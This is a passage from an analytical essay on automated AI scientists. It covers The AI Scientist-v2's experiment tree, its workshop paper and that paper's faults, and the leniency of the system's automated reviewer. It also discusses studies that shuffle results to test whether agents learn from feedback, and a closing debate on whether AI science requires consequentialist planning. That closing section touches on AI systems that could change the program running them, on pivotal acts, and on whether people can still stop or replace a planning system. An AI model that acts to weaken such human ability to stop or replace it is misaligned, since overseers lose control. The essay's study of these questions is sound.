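With a debug probability of 1.0, the system always tried to repair a broken experiment before improving a working one, unless it had reached the limit on repairs. In later tests, Lu and colleagues lowered the probability to 0.2.

### One branch of a published run

Lu and colleagues published records from a run about shortcuts in image recognition. If most of the 7s in a set of training images are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape. The system's idea was to penalise networks that do this. Let ℓ be the network's error on an image and let α control how strongly the image is coloured. Training then minimises

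ℓ + λ(∂ℓ/∂α)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂α is large when a small change in colour has a big effect on the error, so the penalty encourages the network to ignore colour. The main measure of success was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of digit and colour the network handles worst.

In stage 1, three working versions of the experiment reached worst-group accuracies of about 70%, 95% and 96%.

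The clearest case of a choice that depended on a measured result came in stage 2. The system had first tuned only the learning rate. According to its plan, this improved little on ordinary training, so it extended the search to batch size and training length. It also added a second dataset, of clothing images. The plan is only moderate evidence that the result led to these changes, because it gives the model's own stated reason. The second dataset is even weaker evidence, since stage 2 requires two datasets regardless of the results.

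After this tuning, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the digits from 94.4% to 95.4% but lowered it on the clothing from 31.5% to 31.1%. The run moved on to stage 3, although the new method had beaten ordinary training on only one dataset.

In stage 3, the system redesigned the penalty and tested three variants. Every method, including ordinary training, now scored 100% on the digits and the clothing, so those datasets could no longer show which was best. On a third dataset, of small photographs, ordinary training scored 80.9%, the best variant 81.5% and a "multi-scale" variant only 71.1%.

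The vision-language model misread the plots of these results, commenting that the multi-scale variant had done slightly better than the others on the photographs. The system stored this comment in the node. When the system prompts a language model to improve an experiment, it includes both the measured results and the comments on the plots, so a false comment can influence the next choice.

### Ideas, experiments and manuscripts

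The tree search covers only the middle of the process. Before the search, a language model proposes research ideas, looks for similar work in the literature and revises its proposals. Its prompt includes its earlier proposals, so that it can suggest something different, but no experimental results. After the search, the system writes a manuscript. In the trial, people chose which manuscripts to submit.

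The trial took place at a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop welcomes negative results in deep learning. Lu and colleagues report how much work the system produced for each of the three papers they submitted:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
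| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The first two papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas. The 2025 preprint instead gives about twenty ideas for each of the two pools.

People selected the work in three steps. They first chose ideas that fitted the workshop and seemed achievable. They then rejected experiments whose code had errors or didn't test the hypothesis properly. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and excessive length. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says the team submitted the three papers it considered best, taking quality and diversity into account.

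Choosing ideas was generate-and-rank search with human judges. The judges chose drafts after the experiments, so they could use the results, but no further experiment depended on their choice.

This selection could have greatly improved the submissions. If the 24 drafts of the first paper were independent and the judges' opinions had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the chosen draft would be about one standard deviation better than average. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, not how often it would. One success in three submissions is therefore not an estimate of the system's usual success rate.

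### The accepted paper and its faults

The reviewers gave the paper on compositional regularization scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. This placed it in about the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers before submission. The workshop therefore never did the final meta-review, which Sakana AI acknowledges could in theory have led to rejection. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought the paper would very likely have been accepted.

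The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system proposed a penalty on large changes in a network's representations from one step of the input to the next. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made learning worse. The original idea included tests on translation and standard language datasets, but the paper used only artificial arithmetic expressions.

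Yamada and colleagues found several faults in the paper and its code:

- The training and test data overlapped by about 57%.
- The text confused the network's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol, with its hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next.
- One caption misinterpreted the validation loss.
- A figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming another, which contradicted the text.
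- The paper credited a 2016 textbook with a type of network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997.

The overlap is especially serious because the paper is about how well networks handle expressions that weren't in their training data. The tree search wasn't designed to catch this error, since overlapping data doesn't crash the code or spoil the plots. The overlap can even raise a node's accuracy, which would make the system more likely to build on that node.

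The workshop reviewers assessed the paper independently of the team, and two of them allowed the team to publish their reviews. Both recommended acceptance and valued the negative result. One asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other kinds of network. The other wanted a wider range of tasks and reported low confidence in their own review.

The more confident reviewer said the penalty acted on the hidden states, but the code applied it to the embeddings. Yamada and colleagues say the paper's wording makes this mistake easy. The reviewers judged the manuscript, not the code, so passing peer review is weak evidence that the experiments were sound.

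The team largely agreed with the reviewers, and considered the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and not good enough for the main conference. In response to the possible objection that it had chosen a workshop for failed research, Sakana AI argued that science needs places to publish negative results and that researchers focus too much on successes. In a talk at the workshop, Yamada and colleagues said that checking the system's output takes a lot of time and that the system has trouble producing new, important hypotheses.

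### Automated reviews and larger trees

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer from OpenAI's o4-mini to evaluate more papers than people could read. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. They compared the reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent some papers to two separate committees.

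Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on accepted and rejected papers. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in its training data, and 66% on papers from 2025. The human committees also scored 66%. In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI said these results suggest that the system is as reliable as human reviewers.

However, the Automated Reviewer is much more lenient than the human committees. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. It also rejected 17% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while the NeurIPS committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other committee had accepted. The two conferences received different papers, so the comparison is inexact. But a lenient reviewer is a particular problem for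 a system that produces many weak papers.

The Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer language models. The finding that papers improve with a larger compute budget is also based on its scores. To test the effect of compute, Lu and colleagues saved a stage 3 tree and picked the best of its first 2, 4 or 8 nodes, or of all 16. They then gave stage 4 as many nodes as they had considered from stage 3. The average score rose with the number of nodes but stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10.

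Each average came from 30 reviews of six papers based on three ideas. The reviews are not independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 30 independent reviews.

As with longer runs of Kosmos, the improvement might not come from adaptation, because a larger tree also gives the judge more experiments to choose from. The team could test this by comparing a 16-node tree with 16 experiments that all start from the same code and use no earlier results.

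### Applying the four questions

The system adds new experimental results to the tree whenever it runs its code. In stages 1 and 3, these results also affect the next experiment, because the language model receives the measured results of the experiment it has to improve or the error message of the one it has to fix.

An annotated tree from Lu and colleagues gives examples of such changes. In one node, the system balanced its data because some combinations of digit and colour would otherwise have had no images. In another, it fixed an array error by leaving the images out of a table. A list of experiments written in advance would probably not include that fix, because the system had to run the code to find the error.

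The evidence is weaker for stages 2 and 4, where the published prompts give the language model the starting code and the setting or part to change, but no measured results. The system records what it has tried to avoid repetition, and it repairs crashes, but otherwise it could be working through a list.

Neither paper reports replacing the real results with false ones, which would be the decisive check. This would be fairly easy because the code is public and the system stores each node's results in a structured record. A tester could pause stage 3, swap the measurements, plots and comments of two working nodes, and see whether the system chose a different node to extend.

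The scaffold decides whether to repair or improve an experiment and when to move to the next stage. The language models choose among the working nodes and write the new experiments. People supplied the topic and, in the trial, chose the ideas.

Choices within a stage are greedy. A language model picks the node that looks best now and is then prompted to find the biggest issue and suggest an improvement "for the next step". The prompts for repairing and improving experiments omit the number of nodes left, so the model can't adjust its choices to the remaining budget.

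The AI Scientist-v2 therefore uses generate-and-rank search to choose an idea and greedy adaptive planning to investigate it.

### Executed trees and imagined trees

The phrase "tree search" suggests lookahead because chess programs also search trees. Each node in a chess program's tree is a hypothetical position, and the program may examine millions of them before making a move. It values each move by the positions at the ends of the branches that follow, so it can choose a move that looks bad at first.

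Each node in The AI Scientist-v2's tree is an experiment that the system has already run. The system doesn't predict the results of several possible experiments before deciding which to run, so its search is closer to trial and error with a record of past results than to a chess program's lookahead. Lu and colleagues also describe no step that raises an earlier node's rating because its descendants did well.

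The memory is still valuable when an attempted improvement fails, because the system can return to an earlier experiment. This is easy with software, since a copy of the code works as well as the original. Birch could do the same only if it could restore its cells to the condition they were in before each test.

If a language model predicted the results of possible experiments, the system could search a tree of those predictions before running an experiment. It could compare several sequences and run only the first step of the best one. Whether this would help depends on how accurate the predictions are, because errors would build up from one step to the next.

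There is a good argument that the system does plan ahead, because its stages form a long-term plan. A simple working prototype provides little evidence about whether an idea is right, but it makes later experiments more useful, like the first sequencing test in the strain comparison. A purely greedy system might skip this step and test the idea immediately with unreliable code.

As with Birch's written protocol, this lookahead came from the people who wrote the plan. Yamada and colleagues designed the four stages to imitate how human research usually proceeds, and the system follows them in the same order for every topic. The developers also wrote the prompts with later steps in mind. In one, they tell the language model never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour "because we'll take care of that later", which the replication nodes do.

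The language model does some longer-term planning of its own when it proposes an idea. For the accepted paper, it listed six groups of experiments, including ablations and comparisons with other methods. But it wrote this list before it had any results, and the final paper left out much of it. A clearer sign of lookahead would be a run in which the system itself chose to use several nodes for work with no immediate benefit, such as building a dataset that only a later experiment would need.

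## Experiments that measure whether AI agents learn from results

A language model can receive experimental results without learning anything from them. Suppose an automated scientist finds a working eye drug on its twentieth test. The first 19 results may have led the model to the right kind of drug. But the model may instead have chosen the drug based on existing literature, or twenty tries may have been enough to find a working drug by chance.

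Researchers separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If an agent does equally well with false results, it owes its success to prior knowledge or the number of tries. If it beats an equal number of tests chosen without feedback, the number of tries can't explain its success. In most of the biology and chemistry studies, the agent chooses a test and a program looks up the result, which a laboratory has already measured. Researchers can therefore repeat a run many times without new laboratory work.

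### Shuffled outcomes

Gupta and colleagues ran their shuffling test on BioDiscoveryAgent, which searches for genes that have a chosen effect on cells when a laboratory suppresses them. In one dataset, the effect was a change in the production of an immune signalling protein. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes, including between 654 and 943 hits, and the agent could test 640 genes. Averaging across the datasets gives these numbers of hits:

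| Model | Real results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Testing random genes found 30.3 hits on average. Claude found far more even with shuffled results, so its advantage came from prior knowledge. Qwen did no better than random choice with the real results, so it had no advantage that shuffling could remove. The evidence that capable models ignore feedback therefore came from a single large model released in 2024.

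The results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues also tested Linear UCB, a statistical method that favours candidates with high predicted values or high uncertainty. Using Qwen's internal representations of the genes, it found 54 hits on average, almost twice as many as Qwen. The method had no other knowledge of biology, so its advantage most likely came from better use of the results.

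In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and reached a different conclusion. They used images of cells in which researchers had switched off about 8,000 different genes. The agent looked for genes that changed one measurement of the cells' appearance, such as their texture. It tested 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and the team repeated this ten times for each of ten measurements.

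| What the agent saw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| Real results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. The agent using Sonnet 4.6 found about 11 more hits with real results than with shuffled ones. Prior knowledge, the number of tests and the length of the prompt can't explain this difference, because they were the same in both conditions. But the shuffled results may have misled the agent, so the gain of 8.9 hits over seeing no results is a better estimate of how much the real results helped.

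The agent's logs suggest that it used the results by testing the other parts of a protein complex when one part was a hit. The scaffold helped by adding the most common opening letters of successful genes' names to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so these letters point towards promising families. The experiment therefore shows that the whole system learned from results, but not how much the language model worked out by itself.

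Wainrib and colleagues conclude that models can learn from such feedback only above a certain level of ability. Two versions of Claude are weak evidence for a threshold, and at least part of the difference between them has a simpler explanation. About 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were real but not on the list of available genes, so the program replaced them with random choices. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 9%. The older model may have drawn sensible conclusions from its results but then requested tests that weren't available.

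*Biology-in-the-loop* tested a wider range of biological questions using 20 CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to find the genes behind a cell's behaviour. The budget was again ten rounds of 100 genes. Without results, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.38 times as many hits as random choice, and with results it found 4.71 times as many. GLM-5.1 improved from 3.65 to 4.00 times. Prior knowledge alone can't explain these gains, but it accounts for about nine-tenths of each model's advantage over random choice.

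### Whether the next choice changes

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, directly measured whether a model changed its next experiment in response to earlier results, which a count of hits doesn't show. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 trials per run to choose settings for retraining a neural network that predicts the solutions of differential equations. Each trial retrained the network with the chosen settings and returned its error.

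The team stopped the model at several points in 18 runs, reassigned the scores among the settings it had already tried, and asked for its next proposal. To compare two proposals, they used the distance

d = (1/12) × (Σ differences in numerical settings + number of categorical settings that differ)

with each numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing one categorical setting, such as the type of learning-rate schedule, therefore gives a distance of 1/12, or about 0.083.

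The control kept every score in its place but rewrote it in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2. Shuffling the scores moved the next proposal about 0.085 further than this control did, and the effect was positive in all 18 runs. Rewriting the numbers changed the proposal no more than asking the same question twice did. The model therefore passed the decisive check for adaptive planning, because prior knowledge and repeated sampling can't explain the change when only the scores' positions differed.

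The same study shows that a good final result is weak evidence of learning. The model's first proposal, made before it saw any scores, typically beat 91.7% of the randomly chosen settings for the same problem. The model beat random search in all 36 runs and a standard statistical optimiser in 35. With such a good start, it might have won many of these comparisons without using any scores. Chan and Mora Jimenez don't claim that the model responded rationally to the scores or that its response improved the final network.

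A model can also respond too strongly to new results. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five models on seven datasets about proteins, chemical reactions and materials. They used each model's written reasoning and the candidates it chose to estimate its beliefs, then checked how those beliefs changed after each batch of results.

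Akke and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to new results. A rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident. But the models' changes were predictable, because strongly held beliefs tended to weaken after the next batch of results and weakly held ones tended to strengthen. The first batch, of only three to ten results, moved the models' beliefs about three times as much as a typical later batch.

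Passing a shuffling test shows that a model's choices depend on results, but the model may still learn badly from them. A model that overreacts to results would pass easily, because false results would change its choices a great deal.

Akke and colleagues offer another explanation for why shuffling made no difference to Gupta's agents. The models in their study tended to choose candidates similar to the ones already in their prompts. Shuffling moves the labels but leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a model with this tendency might search the same area whether or not the labels are shuffled. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, but how strongly a model intended to explore had almost no relation to how unusual its choices were.

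When the team removed the list of past results from the prompt but kept a statistical tool trained on those results, the model's choices became much more exploratory. The effect on performance was unclear, because local search works well on some datasets.

### Equal numbers of executed experiments

An inaccurate judge can make generate-and-rank search look worse than it is, so a fair comparison with adaptive search requires running every candidate from both methods. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that turns written research ideas into code, runs the code and returns the scores. The task was to find a better way to train a small language model in 25 minutes.

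In the adaptive search, GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas, saw a selection of them with their scores, and proposed 80 more. In plain sampling, GPT-5 proposed the same total number without feedback, and the team kept the best. The two methods did about equally well with 80 ideas, before the adaptive search had used any results. With 160 and 240 ideas, the adaptive search did significantly better.

Neither the number of samples nor a poor judge can explain this advantage. But the comparison covered one model on one task, and part of the advantage may not have come from the scores. The scaffold prompted the model to combine successful ideas in one part of each batch and to propose ideas unlike the earlier ones in the rest. Seeing its earlier ideas could have helped the model avoid repeating itself, even if all the scores had been false. Adding a third group with shuffled scores would test this.

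The benefit also stopped growing early for two of the three models that Si and colleagues used in longer searches. In a second task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. It reached its best result at epoch 2 of the search. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Its best recipe for the first task cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human recipe took 2.1.

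Si and colleagues also trained a model on the scores instead of showing them in its prompt. This raised the average score of its ideas but not the best score, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to run. The higher average might be useful to a company that needs reliable ideas, but not to a scientist looking for one exceptional result.

Giving systems equal budgets can also make it unclear what a comparison is testing. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of agents with Autoresearch, a single agent that improves a program one step at a time. When training a language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took Autoresearch 65. When both started from one of the team's best programs, the team found seven further improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments.

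The number of experiments can't explain the team's advantage. But both systems received their results, so the comparison measures the benefit of teamwork, including the extra thinking that several agents do before each experiment, rather than the benefit of feedback. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its agents controlled a real optical instrument and used the measurements to revise their hypotheses, but the ablations tested the agent that questions those hypotheses. They show that criticism improved the plans, but can't show how much the measurements improved them.

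### Giving the choice of experiment to a statistical method

If language models know a lot but handle results poorly, a sensible design has the model supply ideas and another method choose the tests. Gupta and colleagues built a simple version called LLMNN. In each round, the language model names five genes, and a program fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to them.

The best version of LLMNN, with Claude 4 Sonnet, averaged 90.7 hits across the five datasets. The ordinary agent found 58.6 with the same model and a tool for looking up similar genes. When the program chose the five starting genes at random, the average fell to 48.1. The language model therefore increased the number of hits, and the number of tests can't explain the increase. But nobody shuffled the results LLMNN received, so these comparisons don't show that its model learned from them. The method also did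 much worse on the 20 screens in *Biology-in-the-loop*, where it found only 2.39 times as many hits as random choice.

In the most successful hybrid on those screens, a language model chooses the first three batches, when there is little data and general knowledge of biology is most useful. A smaller neural network, trained on 1,349 earlier screens, chooses the other seven. With Gemini as the language model, this hybrid found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice, compared with 4.71 times for Gemini alone and 4.83 times for the network alone.

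Training rewarded the network only for hits beyond those that a version without access to results would have found. In one example, it had results for 300 genes, including 24 hits. Using these results raised the number of hits in its next batch of 100 genes from seven to eleven. Most of the evidence for the hybrid is less specific to learning from results, because the network's knowledge of earlier screens helps it choose genes even without new results.

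Murphy tested Model Discovery Agent (MDA), in which ordinary code chooses each experiment, on three kinds of simulated system. MDA could run a total of up to 25 experiments for chemical reactions, six for blood glucose and ten for a nerve cell.

Murphy reports that MDA learned from fewer experiments than the baselines. MDA differs from an ordinary agent in both how it chooses experiments and how it makes predictions, so comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible. Murphy therefore included two versions of a language model that predicts results directly from data. One version chooses its own experiments, and the other receives data from experiments that MDA chose. Both use the same number of experiments and the same prediction method, so any difference in their performance comes from the choice of experiments.

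Results on two of the reaction laws show that informative experiments aren't enough by themselves. The threshold for success was an error of 0.05. After 15 experiments, MDA had an error of 0.033 on a complicated law involving temperature and an inhibitor, while a system that relied more on its language model had an error of 0.750. On a simpler law, MDA's error was 0.115 and the other system's was 0.018. MDA had fitted a curve that levels off at high concentrations, but the true curve keeps rising.

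A language model can also interfere with a statistical method that works well. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compares several ways to divide the work when laboratory tests are scarce. The recovery score was 0.406 when a language model adjusted the statistical model and a fixed rule chose the tests, and 0.391 when the language model also controlled the choice of tests. It was 0.390 when the system asked the language model for only one recommendation, so repeated feedback had no detectable benefit. The data don't rule out a benefit, and they don't show whether feedback helped the language model when the fixed rule chose the tests.

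Small studies may be unable to detect a modest benefit. In *FGSS-BO*, which compared only six pairs of runs, giving the hypothesis-management component the true outcomes instead of shuffled ones raised the average final score by 0.0275, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.085. This result is compatible with a useful improvement or a slight loss.

### Longer research projects

In the studies above, the scaffold made the agent run experiments, but an agent left to choose may not run any. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) gives agents data about a simulated population and asks them to find drug targets. Agents requested experiments in only 145 of the 360 runs in which they had a budget for them. Some agents that did get results couldn't read them because they misread the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake in nine of 18 runs, and Claude Opus 5 made it in none of 39.

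In one successful run, Haiku tested three candidates at once, kept the two that worked and dropped the third. At this step it used the results to reach a conclusion but not to choose another experiment, so the step resembles Ash testing a shortlist.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two longer projects, each based on an unpublished paper so that the agents couldn't succeed by remembering the answer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, often because of tests on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying a new approach. Both projects ended with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a shortage of tries doesn't explain the failures.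 The original papers' authors rejected both results, but they knew an AI had produced them, and two projects are too few to support a general conclusion.

An early test can therefore influence an agent too much as well as too little. These agents responded to results by dropping their first goals, but they didn't check whether the tests were good enough to justify doing so. Birch's staff do this when a drug fails, by checking whether it got into the cells.

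### When prior knowledge leaves little for results to add

The two large gene studies with recent models each allowed 1,000 tests in ten rounds, but results helped the agents far more in one study than in the other.

| Study and model | Hits without results, compared with random choice | Extra hits from real results |
|---|---|---|
| Wainrib and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 times as many | 44% |
| *Biology-in-the-loop*, GLM-5.1 | 3.7 times as many | 10% |
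| *Biology-in-the-loop*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 times as many | 8% |

One likely reason is that researchers have published more about which genes help a cell survive or respond to a drug than about which ones change the texture of its image. A model that can already name many of the right genes has less to gain from feedback. But the studies also used different models and prompts, and only Wainrib's scaffold supplied the first letters of successful genes' names.

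The strength of prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because results varied just as much within Wainrib's study. Real results raised the average from 17.0 hits to 43.1 for one measurement, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 for another. Wainrib and colleagues found the largest gains where hits belonged to the same gene families, so that finding one helped identify several more. Where hits were scattered, finding one was little help in choosing which gene to test next, so even a perfect reasoner would have gained little.

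In the chemistry tests by Akke and colleagues, by contrast, prior knowledge helped little. The researchers replaced the names of chemicals with unrelated words, such as "Lamborghini", "birch" and "bird", so that the models could learn only from results. Knowing the real chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of tests in a run of ten, and the uncertainty range included zero. On average, the models still did worse than the best statistical method, so the results contained information that the models failed to use.

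A small benefit from feedback can therefore mean that the model already knew the answer, that the results contained little useful information, or that the model failed to use the information they contained. Giving the same results to a statistical method can help distinguish these cases. In the CRISPR screens, Gemini found about 25% of all the hits and the hybrid found about 28%, so Gemini's prior knowledge had not led it to all the hits that could be found. For the neural network in Chan and Mora Jimenez's study, the model's first guess was so good that there was much less room for improvement over 20 trials. Prior knowledge would not help with the search for a threshold dose if all sixteen doses really were equally likely, because only the results could show where to look.

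## Does scientific discovery require consequentialist planning?

In their 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky and Ngo considered why an AI that does science might be harder to make safe than one that proves theorems. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky added that, on many interpretations of science, it has to think up experiments too, which he described as planning.

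His point about experiments suggests an argument for the consequentialism thesis:

1. New discoveries need new evidence.
2. Getting that evidence efficiently means choosing experiments in the light of earlier results.
3. Choosing those experiments well requires lookahead.
4. Lookahead is consequentialist planning.
5. In a capable AI scientist, this planning happens inside the AI.

If all five premises are true, a capable AI scientist has to do consequentialist planning. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo set out the argument in these steps, and its conclusion is stronger than Yudkowsky's claim about what machine learning would produce by default.

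### Discoveries from existing evidence

The best objection to premise 1 is that the evidence for some discoveries already exists in papers that nobody has connected. Suppose one paper reports that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another reports that the enzyme is overactive in an eye disease. Ash could connect them without running an experiment. Co-Scientist's explanation of how cf-PICIs spread between bacteria was this kind of discovery if, as Penadés said, the necessary information was already public. Mathematics is an even clearer exception, because reasoning alone can settle whether a conjecture is true.

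But a connection between papers is usually only a hypothesis. If each of Ash's two papers has an 80% chance of being right about the relevant cells, and blocking the enzyme has a 50% chance of helping patients, the drug has a 32% chance of working. More reading might change these estimates, but someone will probably have to test the drug. Premise 1 therefore holds for most claims about drugs and mechanisms, except where existing evidence is strong enough to settle the question.

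Even when a discovery needs new evidence, an AI doesn't have to choose how to get it. Ngo gave the example of an AI that learns from a file of the latest results from the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky agreed that studying other people's observations might be less dangerous than active science, but doubted that it would be useful enough. He was looking for a "pivotal act", an achievement powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he knew of none that required only that kind of study. A pivotal act is a much higher standard than a scientific discovery. An AI that read new results from thousands of laboratories could make many discoveries while people chose all the experiments.

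### The cost of a fixed list

Premise 2 is weaker when tests take little time or money. In mathematics and program search, as Zitnik points out, a computer can often check a candidate almost immediately and for almost no money, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Some of these methods, including FunSearch, also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but choosing well matters less when testing a bad candidate wastes so little. Zitnik argues that comparable progress in biomedicine requires a closed loop, because each test there is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

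In the search for a threshold dose, the choice between a fixed batch and an adaptive search depends on money and time. Suppose each test costs $100 and each round takes a week. With 16 possible doses, a fixed batch costs $1,500 and takes one week, while an adaptive search costs $400 and takes four. The batch is the better choice if each week saved is worth more than about $370. With 1,024 doses, each week saved would have to be worth more than about $11,000.

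A fixed list may also be impossible to write. The laboratory can list all the doses before it starts, but until Kosmos found that one flippase becomes less active with age, it had no reason to list tests of others. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for open-ended research, where a result can raise a question nobody had thought to ask.

### Greedy choice and preparatory work

One objection to premise 3 is that greedy selection can be nearly as good as lookahead when experiments have diminishing returns, and a laboratory can often make up the difference by running more experiments.

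The reply is that some useful steps have no immediate value, like sequencing the first patient's bacteria in the strain comparison. Suppose Birch's staff could spend two months engineering cells that glow when a drug reaches its target. The cells would reveal nothing about the disease by themselves, but they would make every later test faster and clearer. A program that scored each step only by what it immediately revealed would never select this one.

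However, a system can take such a step without working out its later benefits. A language model trained on thousands of papers might suggest the glowing cells because successful projects often start by building a good test. Arbital calls behaviour like this pseudoconsequentialist. One of its examples is a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating moves that won before, without predicting what moving the paddle will do. Another is natural selection, which has no foresight but produces bodies that look designed for reproduction. The difference becomes obvious when circumstances change. For example, people began using birth control, but their genes still reflect an environment without it.

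A habit learned from old projects could fail in the same way in a new field, where nobody knows which tools are worth building. Yudkowsky and Ngo roughly agreed that one can recognise such shallow knowledge by giving the AI a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky added that Codex, a language model for programming, had already shown that some skills he might have expected to be separate were very closely related.

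Good research therefore requires choices that reflect their later consequences, but predicting those consequences is necessary mainly when past experience is a poor guide. Cases where past experience is a good guide limit premise 3 less than they first seem to, because the consequentialism thesis is about hard, novel tasks.

### From planning experiments to planning in general

Premise 4 is true under Arbital's definition because a program that compares sequences of experiments by what they would reveal is choosing them for their predicted consequences.

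A greedy program that maximises expected information gain does the same for one experiment at a time, so the argument could work without lookahead. If premise 3 required only a prediction of what the next experiment would reveal, the 2004 robot scientist would count as a consequentialist.

This makes the conclusion easier to reach but much less worrying. The 2004 robot could choose only among 360 growth tests, so even perfect planning could only have led it to grow yeast with different chemicals. Arbital distinguishes such narrow planning from the human ability to follow consequences from one domain into another. A person can make a chess move to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car and drive it to a shop for milk. An AI that describes its experiments in ordinary language or code has no fixed list of actions, so it could propose ordering a chemical, writing to a colleague or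 changing the program that runs it.

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how easily planning ability spreads from a narrow task to other tasks. Yudkowsky argued by analogy that someone could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, whereas the first AI trained to drive red cars well would almost certainly be able to drive both.

Ngo replied that the ability to reason about affecting the world comes in degrees, and that how much of it an AI has might depend on its training data. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might analyse data very well but forget what it was doing over the course of a month. Ngo also pointed out that systems much narrower than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding, and predicted that the same would happen in many kinds of scientific research. Ngo thought most of the danger came from training AIs to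 achieve long-term goals in rich environments.

Later AI scientists fit Ngo's prediction about breadth poorly, because Co-Scientist, Robin, Kosmos and The AI Scientist-v2 all use general-purpose language models that can also write business plans and emails. But a system can have broad knowledge without pursuing long-term goals, so their design doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about how far planning generalizes.

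### Where the planning happens

The objection to premise 5 is that no single component has to plan the whole project, because people, scaffolds and models share the planning. In The AI Scientist-v2, for example, people choose the topic, the scaffold takes the work through four stages set by its developers, and language models write the experiments.

Yudkowsky warned against concluding from this kind of inspection that a system doesn't plan. A cat's visual cortex may do little planning, and someone examining the cat's neurons one at a time might find none anywhere, yet the whole cat still finds ways to catch mice. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussions, similarly said that if people and AI working together keep revising their plans until they succeed, the combined process is consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense.

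The process as a whole therefore still involves planning when the work is shared, but sharing affects who can stop the process. If a model suggests experiments and Birch's staff choose among them, the staff can refuse a dangerous one. They can also replace the model without losing their understanding of the project.

Developers may give up this protection as they move towards single agents with fewer fixed steps. Edison replaced the fixed cycle in Kosmos with one code-writing agent, and Sakana AI removed the need for human-written templates. But FutureHouse replaced Robin's agent with a fixed notebook, and the new Kosmos gives users more chances to intervene. These examples are too few and too mixed to establish a trend.

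Yudkowsky argued that a book of rules could match a good planner only by containing a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". If Birch's staff wanted to write down every follow-up experiment in advance, and each experiment had two possible results, they would need 7 entries for three rounds, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Sometimes a short rule, such as halving the range of possible doses, can replace them all. Without such a rule, someone or something has to choose the experiments during the project.

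A person can still make those choices. In the future Zitnik describes, scientists decide which experiments to pursue, while AI continuously checks the hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to each result. Leaving the decisions to scientists is practical when an experiment takes weeks. It would be harder with the 2025 version of Kosmos, which performed about 200 tasks in a run of up to 12 hours. A person approving each task would have had less than four minutes per decision.

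### Optimisation without new experiments

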